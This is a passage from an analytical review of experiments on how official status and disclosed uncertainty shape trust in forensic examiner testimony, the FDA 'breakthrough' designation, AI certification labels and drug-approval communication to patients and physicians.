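The mock trials described so far compare witnesses inside a courtroom, where even a party's expert has a kind of official backing because a judge has allowed the testimony. Schweitzer and Saks (2009), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, tested whether this backing matters. In two studies, participants read a summary of a trial that included expert scientific evidence. The researchers varied the judge's decision to admit the evidence, the quality of the evidence and the credibility of the expert. Participants were less critical of the evidence and more persuaded by it when it was presented within a trial than when they saw the same evidence outside a courtroom.

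Telling some participants that the judge had also evaluated the evidence made no difference. Schweitzer and Saks suggest that people already assume judges review evidence before a jury hears it. They conclude that a judge who admits poor evidence gives it credibility it doesn't deserve. Calling this over-reliance is better justified here than in most of these experiments, because they controlled the quality of the evidence.

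The explanation is less certain than the effect, because other features of a trial, such as the oath and the chance of cross-examination, might also make testimony seem more trustworthy. A better test would be to tell jurors that the judge had not reviewed the evidence. If the evidence then became only as persuasive as it is outside the courtroom, jurors' assumption that the judge had reviewed it would be the likely cause.

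If Schweitzer and Saks are right, experiments that compare a court's expert with a party's expert underestimate the effect of official status. Both witnesses benefit from the judge's apparent approval, so the comparison measures only the added effect of formal appointment.

### The "breakthrough" label on drugs

Drug regulation offers a test with a label that patients and doctors encounter in practice. Since 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to designate a drug for a serious condition as a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. In everyday speech, "breakthrough" means a much more definite achievement.

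Krishnamurti and colleagues tested how the public responds to the word "breakthrough" in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). Lincoln Daily News reported that they recruited 597 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The participants had a mean age of 36, and 55% had a degree, according to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation*.

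Each person read one of five short descriptions of a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. A facts-only version explained that the drug met the criteria for the designation without using the word "breakthrough". Another version added "breakthrough" to the same facts, and a third added "promising" instead. The table shows how people judged the drug, with figures from The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs*.

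| Description | Rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective | Called the evidence "strong" or "extremely strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 11% | 43% |
| Facts plus "breakthrough" | 23% | 59% |
| Facts plus "promising" | 25% | 63% |

The official designation "breakthrough" had almost the same effect as "promising", an ordinary adjective that appeared in about half of the FDA's press releases on such drugs. People may therefore have been responding to favourable language rather than to official status. The facts-only group also knew that the FDA had approved the drug and that it met the criteria, so the experiment measured what an enthusiastic word adds to an official decision, not the effect of the agency's authority itself.

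The last two descriptions kept the word "breakthrough" but explained that nobody had established an improvement in survival or symptoms. The share of people who wrongly believed the drug had been "proven to save lives" fell from 31% to 16% when the description said that continued approval "may be" contingent on further trials, and to 10% when it said that approval "is" contingent on them.

Participants also chose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, one described as a "breakthrough" and the other as meeting the breakthrough criteria. Although both descriptions mean the same thing, 92% chose the "breakthrough" drug. A forced choice exaggerates small preferences, so this figure makes the label look far more powerful than the table does. Almost everyone will choose the same drug if they trust it even very slightly more. Similarly, a small difference in credibility may decide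 which of two opposing experts a juror believes.

Physicians also strongly preferred the label. Deak (2016), in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*, describes a survey of 692 internists and specialists by Kesselheim and colleagues. The physicians chose between an "FDA-designated breakthrough drug" and a drug with promising early results that had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. Deak considers the second description the definition of a breakthrough drug, yet 94% of the physicians chose the labeled drug.

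Only one of the two descriptions in this comparison mentioned a serious gap in the evidence, so physicians may have been avoiding that weakness rather than following the FDA. Their choice might also have been sensible, because a breakthrough drug can have evidence of better survival even though the designation doesn't require it. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found that two-thirds of breakthrough-designated approvals between 2013 and 2023 were based on trials whose main measure was a surrogate marker, such as tumour shrinkage. If the trials for the other third measured benefits to patients more directly, a physician who knows only that a drug has the designation is right to think it might have better evidence than the alternative.

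The physicians' other answers are stronger evidence that they misunderstood the designation. According to The Hospitalist's *Survey says docs don't know FDA requirements*, 77% wrongly believed it meant high-quality evidence showed that a drug worked better than existing treatments. About half thought a drug needed strong evidence, such as randomised trials, to earn it. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022) repeated three of the questions in *Physician perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation* and found that physicians were still more likely than not to misunderstand the designation.

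Researchers disagree about whether breakthrough drugs work better than other drugs. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reviews several studies of the label's early years. One found high clinical benefit in a sample of nine cancer drugs. Another, covering 58 new drugs, found no significant difference between breakthrough drugs and others in tumour response or time until the disease progressed. A third compared cancer drugs on four scales of clinical benefit and found an advantage for breakthrough drugs on only two. Physicians are wrong to think the label guarantees strong evidence, but the drugs that carry it may still work somewhat better.

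### Certification labels for AI systems

Researchers have run similar studies with labels certifying that an AI system is trustworthy. For an early one, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively. Interviewees liked the idea, and labels eased concerns, particularly about privacy and data protection.

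Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification of the system more than any other kind of assurance, but understood verification seals the least.

The exception makes sense if a seal works by transferring trust from its issuer. An unfamiliar organisation has little trust to transfer, while a respected regulator might have a great deal. The average effect across all participants can then be close to zero even if the seal strongly influences some of them. However, participants' trust in the issuer predated the study, and people who trust institutions may differ from others in many ways. Randomly assigning the issuer while keeping the seal and the system the same would measure the effect of status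 more cleanly.

Newer work has not settled the disagreement. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers, reviews earlier experiments on labels and finds mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in some studies, while other labels had no effect, perhaps because people didn't understand them. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", where a label helps a product that people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it. If so, a label tested on a popular AI system may show no effect even though it would help an unknown one.

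The study's subtitle also raises the possibility that verification could determine how people invest without affecting how much they say they trust an adviser. Most label experiments ask people about their trust or intentions. If behaviour can change while these answers stay the same, a questionnaire that finds no status effect may miss an important effect on behaviour.

### Stakes, experience and professional judgement

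A mock juror's mistake doesn't send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. The higher stakes of a real trial could shrink the status effect if jurors use status mainly as a shortcut, or enlarge it if they mainly want protection from blame. Real trials also involve days of testimony, which might dilute the influence of one expert's status or tire jurors so much that they rely on it. Interviews with judges who have appointed experts concern real cases, but they can't show how a trial would have gone if a different witness had given the same testimony.

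These experiments also included few professionals. The main exception is the FDA survey of physicians, which asked about imaginary drugs. In practice, physicians can consult other sources. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed 509 physicians for *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (2024). In that survey, 76% reported that FDA approval influenced their decisions about new products "a lot", but 88% gave the same answer about trial data in peer-reviewed journals. Someone who reads the trial report may give official status much less weight than someone who sees only two short descriptions. Busy physicians might, however, overstate how much they read.

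Most participants in these studies also judged a single evaluation and never learned whether it was right. Investors, regulators and doctors deal with the same evaluators for years and can learn from the evaluators' mistakes, so experience might correct excessive trust without formal disclosure, at least where errors become visible. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises an experiment in which people used certified and uncertified AI systems. Certification raised their expectations, so when a certified system performed unreliably, they were more disappointed and their trust fell more sharply. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible for a product whose failures users can see. Experience offers much less protection when a failure is rare or takes years to appear, as with a drug's effect on survival.

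## Experiments on telling jurors about error and disagreement

Researchers have tested disclosure to decision-makers most thoroughly with testimony from forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints, bullets or bite marks and tell a court whether two samples came from the same source. Examiners usually testify for the prosecution, so they lack the neutrality of a court-appointed expert. But many work in accredited laboratories, and officials long vouched for their methods. A 1985 FBI manual called fingerprinting "infallible", according to *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*. The experiments vary what jurors learn about the risk of error while keeping the examiner's standing the same, so they measure the effect of disclosure but not the effect of official status.

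Jurors also come to court with strong beliefs about fingerprints. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013), more than 1,200 people were asked whether everyone's fingerprints are unique, and about 93% said yes. Even if that is true, an examiner often has only a partial print from a crime scene and may match it to the wrong finger.

### Admitting that examiners make mistakes

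Garrett and Mitchell ran two online experiments. In one, 1,252 people, mostly from the United States and India, read a few lines about a masked man who robbed a convenience store. A control group learned only that the police had arrested someone nearby. Everyone else also read one of 15 versions of a fingerprint examiner's testimony. Participants then rated how likely the suspect was to be the robber on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a 50% chance.

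The control group's average rating was 3.16. A plain report of a match raised it to 4.38. Stronger claims of certainty raised it only slightly more, to 4.45, even though one version put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power. When the examiner reported a match but added that the print could have come from someone else, the rating was 3.50, not significantly higher than with no fingerprint evidence.

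That looks like an overreaction. An examiner could truthfully add the same sentence when reporting any match, and it gives no error rate. A juror who gives the evidence no weight because of it will treat an examiner who errs once in ten thousand comparisons the same as one who errs once in ten.

The other experiment, with 689 Americans, found a smaller effect. This time the print was on the handle of the robber's gun, and every version of the testimony mentioned error. Some participants read that the examiner had never made a mistake and that the chance of another source was "infinitesimal". Others read that examiners do sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not be the source. The average rating was 5.41 in the first group, 4.91 in the second and 3.30 in the control group. The first version therefore raised the average by 2.11 points over the control group, and admitting possible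 error removed about 24% of that increase, compared with about 72% for the convenience store print.

The location of the print may explain part of the gap. The shorter story didn't say where in the shop the police had found it, and participants pointed out that the suspect could have been a recent customer. Jurors may stop relying on weak evidence as soon as they have a reason to doubt it, but continue to rely on a print from the gun.

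Some participants in the gun experiment also read a description of the standard fingerprint procedure. The examiner checks that the print has enough detail, compares it side by side with the suspect's, reaches a conclusion, and passes any match to another examiner for verification. The admission of possible error lowered the average rating by about 0.67 points among participants who did not read this description and by about 0.33 among those who did. Garrett and Mitchell present this difference as a finding, but it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A difference that large would appear about one time in twelve even if the description had no effect.

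If the effect is real, it is troubling, because the description contained no evidence of accuracy. The US National Research Council had concluded in 2009 that the procedure was too vague to count as a validated method. The verification step can also mislead jurors, who may count a colleague's verification as a second independent opinion when it adds little to the first. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of verification in firearms work, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion.

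### Error rates and likelihood ratios

Jurors who are told only that errors happen have to guess how often. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) tested whether giving them an actual error rate would help. They had 897 people, recruited online, read about a robbery trial in which a single piece of forensic evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The evidence was either a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison, which is a newer technique. The examiner either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either were generic or included an error rate. Together, these options made eight versions of the trial.

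A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if both samples have the same source, divided by its probability if they have different sources. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for using one:

Odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose the other evidence has persuaded a juror that the odds are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) that the defendant left the print. An expert reports the strength of the print evidence as a likelihood ratio of 100, and the juror multiplies their own odds by it to get 100 to 4, or about a 96% chance. A juror who began at 1 to 1,000 would reach only 1 to 10, or about 9%.

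Participants trusted fingerprints far more than voices. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with a voice comparison. For example, if 20% of jurors had convicted on a voice comparison, about 64% would have convicted on a fingerprint.

Jurors who were told the error rate were less likely to vote guilty when a fingerprint examiner declared an outright match, but not when the examiner gave a likelihood ratio or when the evidence was a voice, according to CSAFE's *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*. CSAFE is the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a publicly funded research centre at Iowa State University.

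One explanation is that the error rate corrected jurors who had thought the evidence nearly infallible and didn't change the views of those who already had doubts. If so, disclosure worked as it should. But the doubts came from unfamiliarity, and CSAFE warns that juries may distrust a new technique even if it is more reliable than an old one.

A laboratory's error rate limits how much a reported match can prove, as in the earlier DNA example. Jurors who hear a likelihood ratio and an error rate separately also have to know whether the ratio already accounts for the error rate. Some participants may have assumed it did, and others may not have known how to use the two numbers together.

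The experiment also doesn't show whether jurors can use an error rate to tell strong methods from weak ones, because it compared instructions that gave a rate with instructions that didn't. To test that, researchers would have to give some jurors a rate of 1% and others 10%, and see whether the difference in their verdicts was reasonable.

A court may struggle to get a meaningful error rate from the examiner. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey by Murrie and colleagues of 183 forensic examiners. Some thought a false match was impossible, while others thought false matches occurred half the time in comparisons of patterns such as fingerprints. When asked, 79% could not cite a source for their estimates.

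### An examiner's own test scores

A general error rate describes the average examiner, but the one testifying may be much better or worse. Proficiency tests measure individual examiners. Experiments that give jurors these test scores are also better at measuring whether jurors respond to an examiner's quality, because they include both good and poor examiners.

Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, gave a nationally representative sample of Americans (more than 1,400, according to the University of Virginia School of Law) a hypothetical criminal case with a fingerprint match. Participants learned whether the examiner's performance on a proficiency test was high, medium, low or very low, and whether the mistakes were false matches, missed matches or a mixture. They gave more weight to examiners with better scores, but the type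 of mistake made no difference.

The type of mistake ought to matter a lot. Suppose two examiners each make ten mistakes in a test with 50 pairs from the same source and 50 from different sources. The over-eager examiner declares nine false matches and misses one real match, so nine of the 58 matches reported are wrong, or about 16%. The cautious examiner declares one false match and misses nine real ones, so one of the 42 matches reported is wrong, or about 2%. Jurors who look only at the total number of mistakes will trust both examiners equally.

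Garrett told the University of Virginia School of Law that jurors incorporate proficiency information "carefully into their conclusions". That is a fair description of how they use information about an examiner's overall skill. But the result on types of mistake suggests that jurors treat the score as a grade for general competence, which helps them tell good examiners from bad ones but leaves out much of what the test measured.

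*Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two mock-trial studies, with 1,398 and 1,420 participants. Participants read a transcript in which the central evidence was either a bite mark on a victim's arm or a fingerprint on a robber's gun. Depending on the version, the examiner reported no mistakes on blind proficiency tests, reported six in the past year, claimed to be highly proficient without proof, or didn't mention proficiency.

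CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* reports that jurors convicted less often when the examiner had made six mistakes than with the other examiners, but most still convicted, 65% in one study and 71% in the other. CSAFE considers this reassuring for laboratories because a low score doesn't completely discredit an examiner, but someone worried about over-reliance could take it as a warning. Which reading is right depends on how many comparisons the tests contained, since six mistakes in 60 would be alarming in evidence that might convict someone, but six in 6,000 would not.

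The examiner's proficiency scores changed jurors' opinions of the examiner but not of the evidence or the method. This may be sensible, since one person's poor score is better evidence about that person than about fingerprint comparison. But it means that proficiency scores can't correct excessive trust in a method that works badly for everyone.

Questionnaires can also miss a change in opinion. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, tested how mock jurors reacted to software that compares bullets. Participants rated reliability and credibility highly in every condition, which left little room on the scale for differences to appear. Verdicts and estimates of guilt are usually more informative than these ratings.

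### Cross-examination

In mock trials, cross-examination often fails to expose an expert's weaknesses, though courts have long relied on it to do so. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports that cross-examination designed to highlight weaknesses in fingerprint evidence had no impact. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) found the same for firearms evidence in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*. Garrett and Mitchell describe similar results for hair comparison (McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, 2009) and a shoe print (Koehler, 2011). In the hair comparison study, an instruction from the judge about the method's limits also failed.

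Other experiments found clear effects. In the Garrett and Mitchell gun experiment, the admission of possible error had at least as much effect when it came out under cross-examination as when the examiner volunteered it. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations* (2019), the witness was a dentist who had matched a bite mark. Jurors found him less credible and convicted less often when he admitted either that his interpretation was subjective or that he had seen case information that was irrelevant to the comparison and could have biased him.

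Garrett and Mitchell suggest that cross-examination works when the answers contradict what jurors assumed or what the witness claimed earlier. It also seems to help if the lawyer has something specific to ask about. In the second study by Crozier and colleagues, a defence lawyer cross-examined some of the examiners. This significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a low score, but had less effect on examiners with perfect scores. Koehler's shoe print study fits this pattern less well. He found that the same kind of concession made the expert less persuasive when the expert volunteered it, but not when a lawyer drew it out.

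The best evidence in this literature that disclosure can make jurors more sensitive to an examiner's quality comes from combining a test score with cross-examination. Cross-examination widened the gap between jurors' judgments of strong and weak examiners. The experiment on the dentist also suggests this, because an examiner who never sees irrelevant case information can't be embarrassed by a question about it. A laboratory could therefore protect its witnesses by improving its procedures.

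### A second expert

The largest changes came from having another expert testify. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) had 1,716 people eligible for jury service read a mock robbery trial. Some versions had no fingerprint evidence, and others had testimony from the prosecution's examiner alone. In the rest, a defence expert replied by explaining the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints (the "method" rebuttal), concluding that this print was too poor to compare ("inconclusive"), or concluding that the defendant could not have left it ("exclusion").

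The conviction figures below come from CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025). The prosecution's examiner raised the share of votes to convict from 24% to 76%, a gain of 52 percentage points. The last column shows the share of that gain that each rebuttal removed.

| Evidence | Voted to convict | Points removed by the rebuttal | Share of the examiner's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% | – | – |
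| Prosecution's examiner alone | 76% | – | – |
| Plus method rebuttal | 58% | 18 | 35% |
| Plus inconclusive rebuttal | 38% | 38 | 73% |
| Plus exclusion rebuttal | 32% | 44 | 85% |

With the inconclusive and exclusion rebuttals, 38% and 32% voted to convict, both above the 24% who convicted with no fingerprint evidence. These votes don't quite support Mitchell's statement, reported by CSAFE, that the two rebuttals "completely neutralized" the fingerprint evidence.

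Still, jurors' response to the exclusion was close to what Bayes' rule implies, since the testimony of two equally reliable experts who contradict each other cancels out. The large effect of the inconclusive rebuttal is more surprising, because that expert did not contradict the match. But the expert also said that the print was unsuitable for comparison, and a juror who believed that had good reason to disregard the prosecution's examiner.

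Responses to the inconclusive rebuttal varied with whether participants thought it was worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. Those who thought false acquittals were worse put the likelihood of guilt at 69% on average, while the others put it at about 55%. A juror who holds that view can reasonably convict on less proof, but the view has no bearing on whether the defendant was the robber. It seems to have affected how participants judged the evidence, as well as how much of it they required. The exclusion rebuttal mostly eliminated the difference between the two groups' estimates.

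The experiment cannot show whether second experts make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, because the prosecution's examiner gave the same testimony every time. In real trials, a rebuttal will help jurors identify bad matches only if defence experts dispute bad matches more often than good ones. The method rebuttal doesn't meet this condition, because a defence expert could give it in any fingerprint case. The other rebuttals might meet it, as long as the defence can't keep hiring experts until one disagrees.

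### Which kinds of disclosure help jurors tell good work from bad

The table compares how each kind of disclosure affected trust and sensitivity to quality.

| What jurors learn | Effect on trust in the evidence | Effect on sensitivity to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners sometimes make mistakes | Removed about 24% of a match's weight in one experiment and 72% in another | Probably none, since the caveat applies to every examiner |
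| The error rate | Lowered guilty votes for an outright fingerprint match, but not for a likelihood ratio or a voice | Untested, since no experiment compared low and high rates |
| The examiner's own test score | Lowered convictions for poor scorers | Improved, though jurors ignored the type of mistake |
| Answers under cross-examination | Often none | Improved when the lawyer could use a poor score |
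| A second expert's opinion | Removed 35% to 85% of the examiner's effect on votes | Untested, since the examiner's work never varied |

The percentages for the caveat and the second expert are only roughly comparable because one set comes from ratings of guilt and the other from votes. A small loss of confidence can change many votes if jurors were already close to acquitting.

Lower trust would be a poor goal in any case, because jurors sometimes trust fingerprint evidence too little. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* (2026) describes innocent defendants whom juries convicted despite fingerprint evidence in their favor. The convenience store experiment may show the same problem. When the prosecution's own examiner testified that the print was not the suspect's, the average guilt rating was 3.06, barely below the control group's 3.16. Participants may have reasoned that any customer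 could have left a print in a shop, or assumed that the prosecution had other evidence. A general warning about fingerprint errors would give jurors another reason to ignore a print that clears someone.

Instead of adding a warning, courts can limit the conclusion an examiner states. In the firearms experiment by Garrett and colleagues, only the most limited of the cautious phrases that judges have imposed on examiners, "cannot exclude the defendant's gun", reduced guilty verdicts. Jurors seem to sort testimony into "match" and "no match" and pay little attention to qualifications within either category. If so, an examiner with weak evidence would do better not to call it a match than to call it a match with reservations.

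### Publishing only the good scores

Proficiency test scores do the most to help jurors tell good examiners from bad ones, but only if jurors see the bad scores. Mitchell and Garrett found that jurors who heard nothing about proficiency gave the testimony roughly as much weight as jurors who heard from a highly proficient examiner, so an examiner with a poor score does better by not disclosing it.

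In one of two studies by Crozier and colleagues, examiners with perfect proficiency scores won no more convictions than those who said nothing about proficiency. In the other, they won more convictions and held up better under cross-examination. CSAFE warns that laboratories could gain a significant advantage by disclosing only high scores.

A hypothetical example shows how publishing only good scores could make matters worse. Suppose that 60 of 100 examiners score well and 40 score badly, and that jurors rate their trust in an examiner from 0 to 10. They give 8 to an examiner with no published score, 9 to one with a good score and 5 to one with a bad score. If no examiners publish their scores, average trust is 8. If they all do, it falls to 7.4, and jurors can see which examiners to doubt. If only the good scorers publish, average trust rises to 8.6, although no examiner has become more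 accurate and jurors still give the 40 poor scorers an 8.

Jurors could protect themselves by treating an examiner's silence about proficiency test scores as a bad sign, as buyers do in Lizzeri's model of certification. But a juror may not know that the tests exist, and an examiner may have no score for innocent reasons. An experiment could test whether jurors become more wary when they learn that a laboratory has scores and won't release them.

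Defence lawyers could also ask for the scores, but they often can't get them. *The Proficiency of Experts*, a law review article by Garrett and Mitchell, reports that judges typically accept credentials in place of proof of proficiency and often reject attempts to obtain test results or introduce them as evidence. It also reports surprisingly high rates of false matches in fingerprint proficiency tests between 1995 and 2016.

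Even if laboratories had to publish every score, they could still choose easy tests. Scurich and Albright examined firearms tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services, a major provider. Examiners generally make errors on 1% or less of these tests, and courts often hear those rates as evidence of an examiner's skill. But the tests are usually easy for a competent examiner, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

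In one hard test in 2023, examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of them. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and almost every examiner ruled it out. For the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches and about half were "inconclusive", which the company scored as correct. Excluding the inconclusive answers would raise the false match rate to more than a third. An examiner could therefore truthfully report very different error rates depending on the test and the scoring rule, and a juror would have no way of knowing which rate applied to the case.

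According to the University of Virginia School of Law, Garrett and Mitchell want legislators to require rigorous proficiency tests, including blind ones, and to make laboratories publish the results. Publication would stop laboratories from hiding bad scores, and blind tests would make it harder for examiners to take more care than usual. Scurich and Albright add that the tests should include comparisons of varying difficulty and count inconclusive answers towards the score, and that courts need evidence that the test is about as hard as real casework.

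## Experiments on telling patients, the public and investors about limits

Experiments on drug approval can show what happens when a trusted public body admits that its approval has limits, which the experiments on forensic testimony can't. The FDA doesn't sell drugs, most patients know its name, and its reviewers record their doubts about new drugs in writing.

### What people think approval means

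In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, published a randomised trial of 2,944 American adults. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% of participants wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company must show a statistically significant effect, but that regulators have never required the effect to be of any particular size. The company also does not have to compare its drug with existing treatments.

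Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the result patients care about. It can change within weeks, while a trial that counts heart attacks may take years. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Wang and colleagues give the example of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because of a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial did not show that it extended women's lives, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

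A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third read that surrogate outcomes do not always translate into outcomes for patients. The rest read the same explanation plus the advice "Ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks." Schwartz and Woloshin repeated the exercise with two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one eight years old. This time the explanation was that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs, and the advice was to ask for one with a longer track record. The figures below come from Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011).

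| Participants who... | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation plus advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for that drug even if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug and thought it safer | 26% | 41% | 40% |

The advice added almost nothing. A regulator can therefore explain what it doesn't know without telling patients which drug to take.

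This trial comes closer than most to testing whether disclosure helps people tell strong evidence from weak. Both drugs in each pair had FDA approval, so a reader who just became suspicious of the FDA would have had no reason to prefer either. But the heartburn explanation may have taught people that older drugs are better, which would mislead them whenever the newer drug has stronger evidence. Some participants apparently followed the hint without believing it, since the share who chose the older drug rose by 19 percentage points, but the share who chose it and thought it safer rose by only about 15.

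A drug may also work even if no trial has yet shown a benefit. Schwartz and Woloshin cited the cholesterol drugs Zetia and Vytorin, whose combined sales reached $1.8 billion in 2007 before a study found no clinical benefit. In 2015, a much larger trial, IMPROVE-IT, found that adding Zetia's active ingredient to a statin modestly reduced heart attacks and strokes. A patient who avoided Zetia in 2007 for lack of evidence made a reasonable choice, even though the drug turned out to help a little.

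Giving people numbers may improve their choices more than a general explanation does. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page table of what happens to people with and without a drug. In a trial of 231 people, 68% of those who saw adverts with this table chose the objectively better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary adverts. That gain is about twice the gain for heartburn drugs in the 2011 trial, though the adverts and the drugs differed. Schwartz and Woloshin had co-founded a company, Informulary, to supply this kind of drug information. They disclosed this interest, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

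### Which doubts change a decision

In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla tested which gaps in the evidence matter most to people. In May 2025, 1,105 American adults read about a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer whose two previous treatments had failed. Only 10% of patients in her situation live another five years. Her doctor told her about a newly approved drug, "Zenova". Participants saw a table of the drug's main benefits and risks and said how likely they would be to take it in her place. They then read one of five statements about a gap in the evidence and answered again.

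The share likely to take the drug fell from 67% to 57% overall. It fell most, from 68% to 53%, after a statement that Zenova had only shrunk tumours and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer. A statement that patients might not notice any improvement lowered the share from 69% to 57%. Learning that researchers had followed patients for only a short time had no statistically significant effect, although the report's figures for that group contradict one another.

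Cherla had no control group that answered twice without reading about a gap. Participants who were asked the same question again straight after bad news may have guessed that the researcher expected a different answer. This worry is more serious because many people became less willing to take Zenova without becoming much less confident in it. Before the statements, 37% of participants were certain that the drug would work well, and afterwards 35% were, a difference that could be due to chance. According to BiotechHunter's *Communicating Multiple Uncertainties Associated With the Benefits and Risks*, a follow-up study with 3,184 participants finished in July 2025. It tested combinations of up to four gaps, so it could show whether several gaps have more effect than one.

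A bigger drop isn't necessarily better, either. The woman in the story had few options left, and an uncertain drug might still have been her best chance. Cancer patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* preferred an uncertain treatment to none, but wanted much firmer evidence when a good alternative existed. So if disclosure helps people decide well, it should change the decisions of patients with alternatives more than those of patients without them. Cherla's experiment can't test this because it gave everyone the same case.

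### What reviewers know and what doctors read

Patients usually learn about drugs from their doctors, and doctors often don't hear about the FDA's doubts. *New Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), by Cherla and colleagues, examined the 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2022. The agency's review documents contained 213 uncertainties about the clinical trials, half of them important to the approval decision. The drug labels, which are the FDA's main way of informing physicians, contained information on 26% of all the uncertainties and 48% of the important ones.

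By those percentages, the labels covered about 51 of the roughly 107 important uncertainties and only about four of the others. So the people who prepared the labels mostly included important uncertainties, but a doctor who read every label carefully would still miss about half of those that had weighed on the FDA's decisions.

Drug companies draft the labels, and the FDA reviews and approves them. Schwartz and Woloshin describe some of the information that labels leave out. The leader of the FDA's review team for Rozerem, a sleeping pill, wrote that the drug's effect was "of marginal clinical significance" and that patients did not seem to notice any benefit. The label didn't mention this. The label for a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept did not tell doctors that the agency's medical and statistical reviewers had both recommended against approval.

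The full reviews are public, but they typically run to hundreds of pages. Wang and colleagues also point out that the reference works doctors consult reproduce the labels, including any omissions. This may partly explain why so many physicians in the earlier surveys misunderstood the "breakthrough" designation. Europe has a similar problem. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* found that 23 of 32 cancer drugs had not been shown to extend life or improve its quality. Seven of the regulator's summaries for the public described benefits in a potentially misleading way. One suggested that shrinking tumours would relieve symptoms, which that drug's trials had not established.

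### How to word uncertainty

A regulator that wants to disclose more must still decide how to phrase it. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) compared several wordings in parallel trials, analysing 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Some versions did not explicitly state how certain the evidence was, some described the uncertainty in plain language, and some used the standard terms of GRADE, a system that health researchers use to grade the certainty of evidence. Each of these three kinds was tested with and without a margin of error, the range in which the true effect probably lies.

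The researchers considered "more unsure than sure" the right conclusion. Among Americans whose summary gave no margin of error, 21% reached it when the summary had no explicit statement about uncertainty, 33% when it used GRADE terms and 37% when it used plain language. In Norway the figures were 42%, 42% and 53%, and the advantage of plain language there could be due to chance. Neither wording helped people understand how uncertain the possible harms were.

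Adding the margin of error to the plain-language version lowered the share of people with the right answer to 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway, because more people wrongly concluded that the evidence was "very unsure". About 73% of the people who saw the margin of error misinterpreted it.

*Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) reports a German experiment in which 1,633 people were each given one of eight summaries about "Oroxil", an invented drug for tinnitus (ringing in the ears). The most confident version stated that studies show the drug can reduce tinnitus. Other versions used more cautious wording or listed up to three reasons for doubt: the studies were small, the participants had all worked around loud noise, and the company had not published all of its studies.

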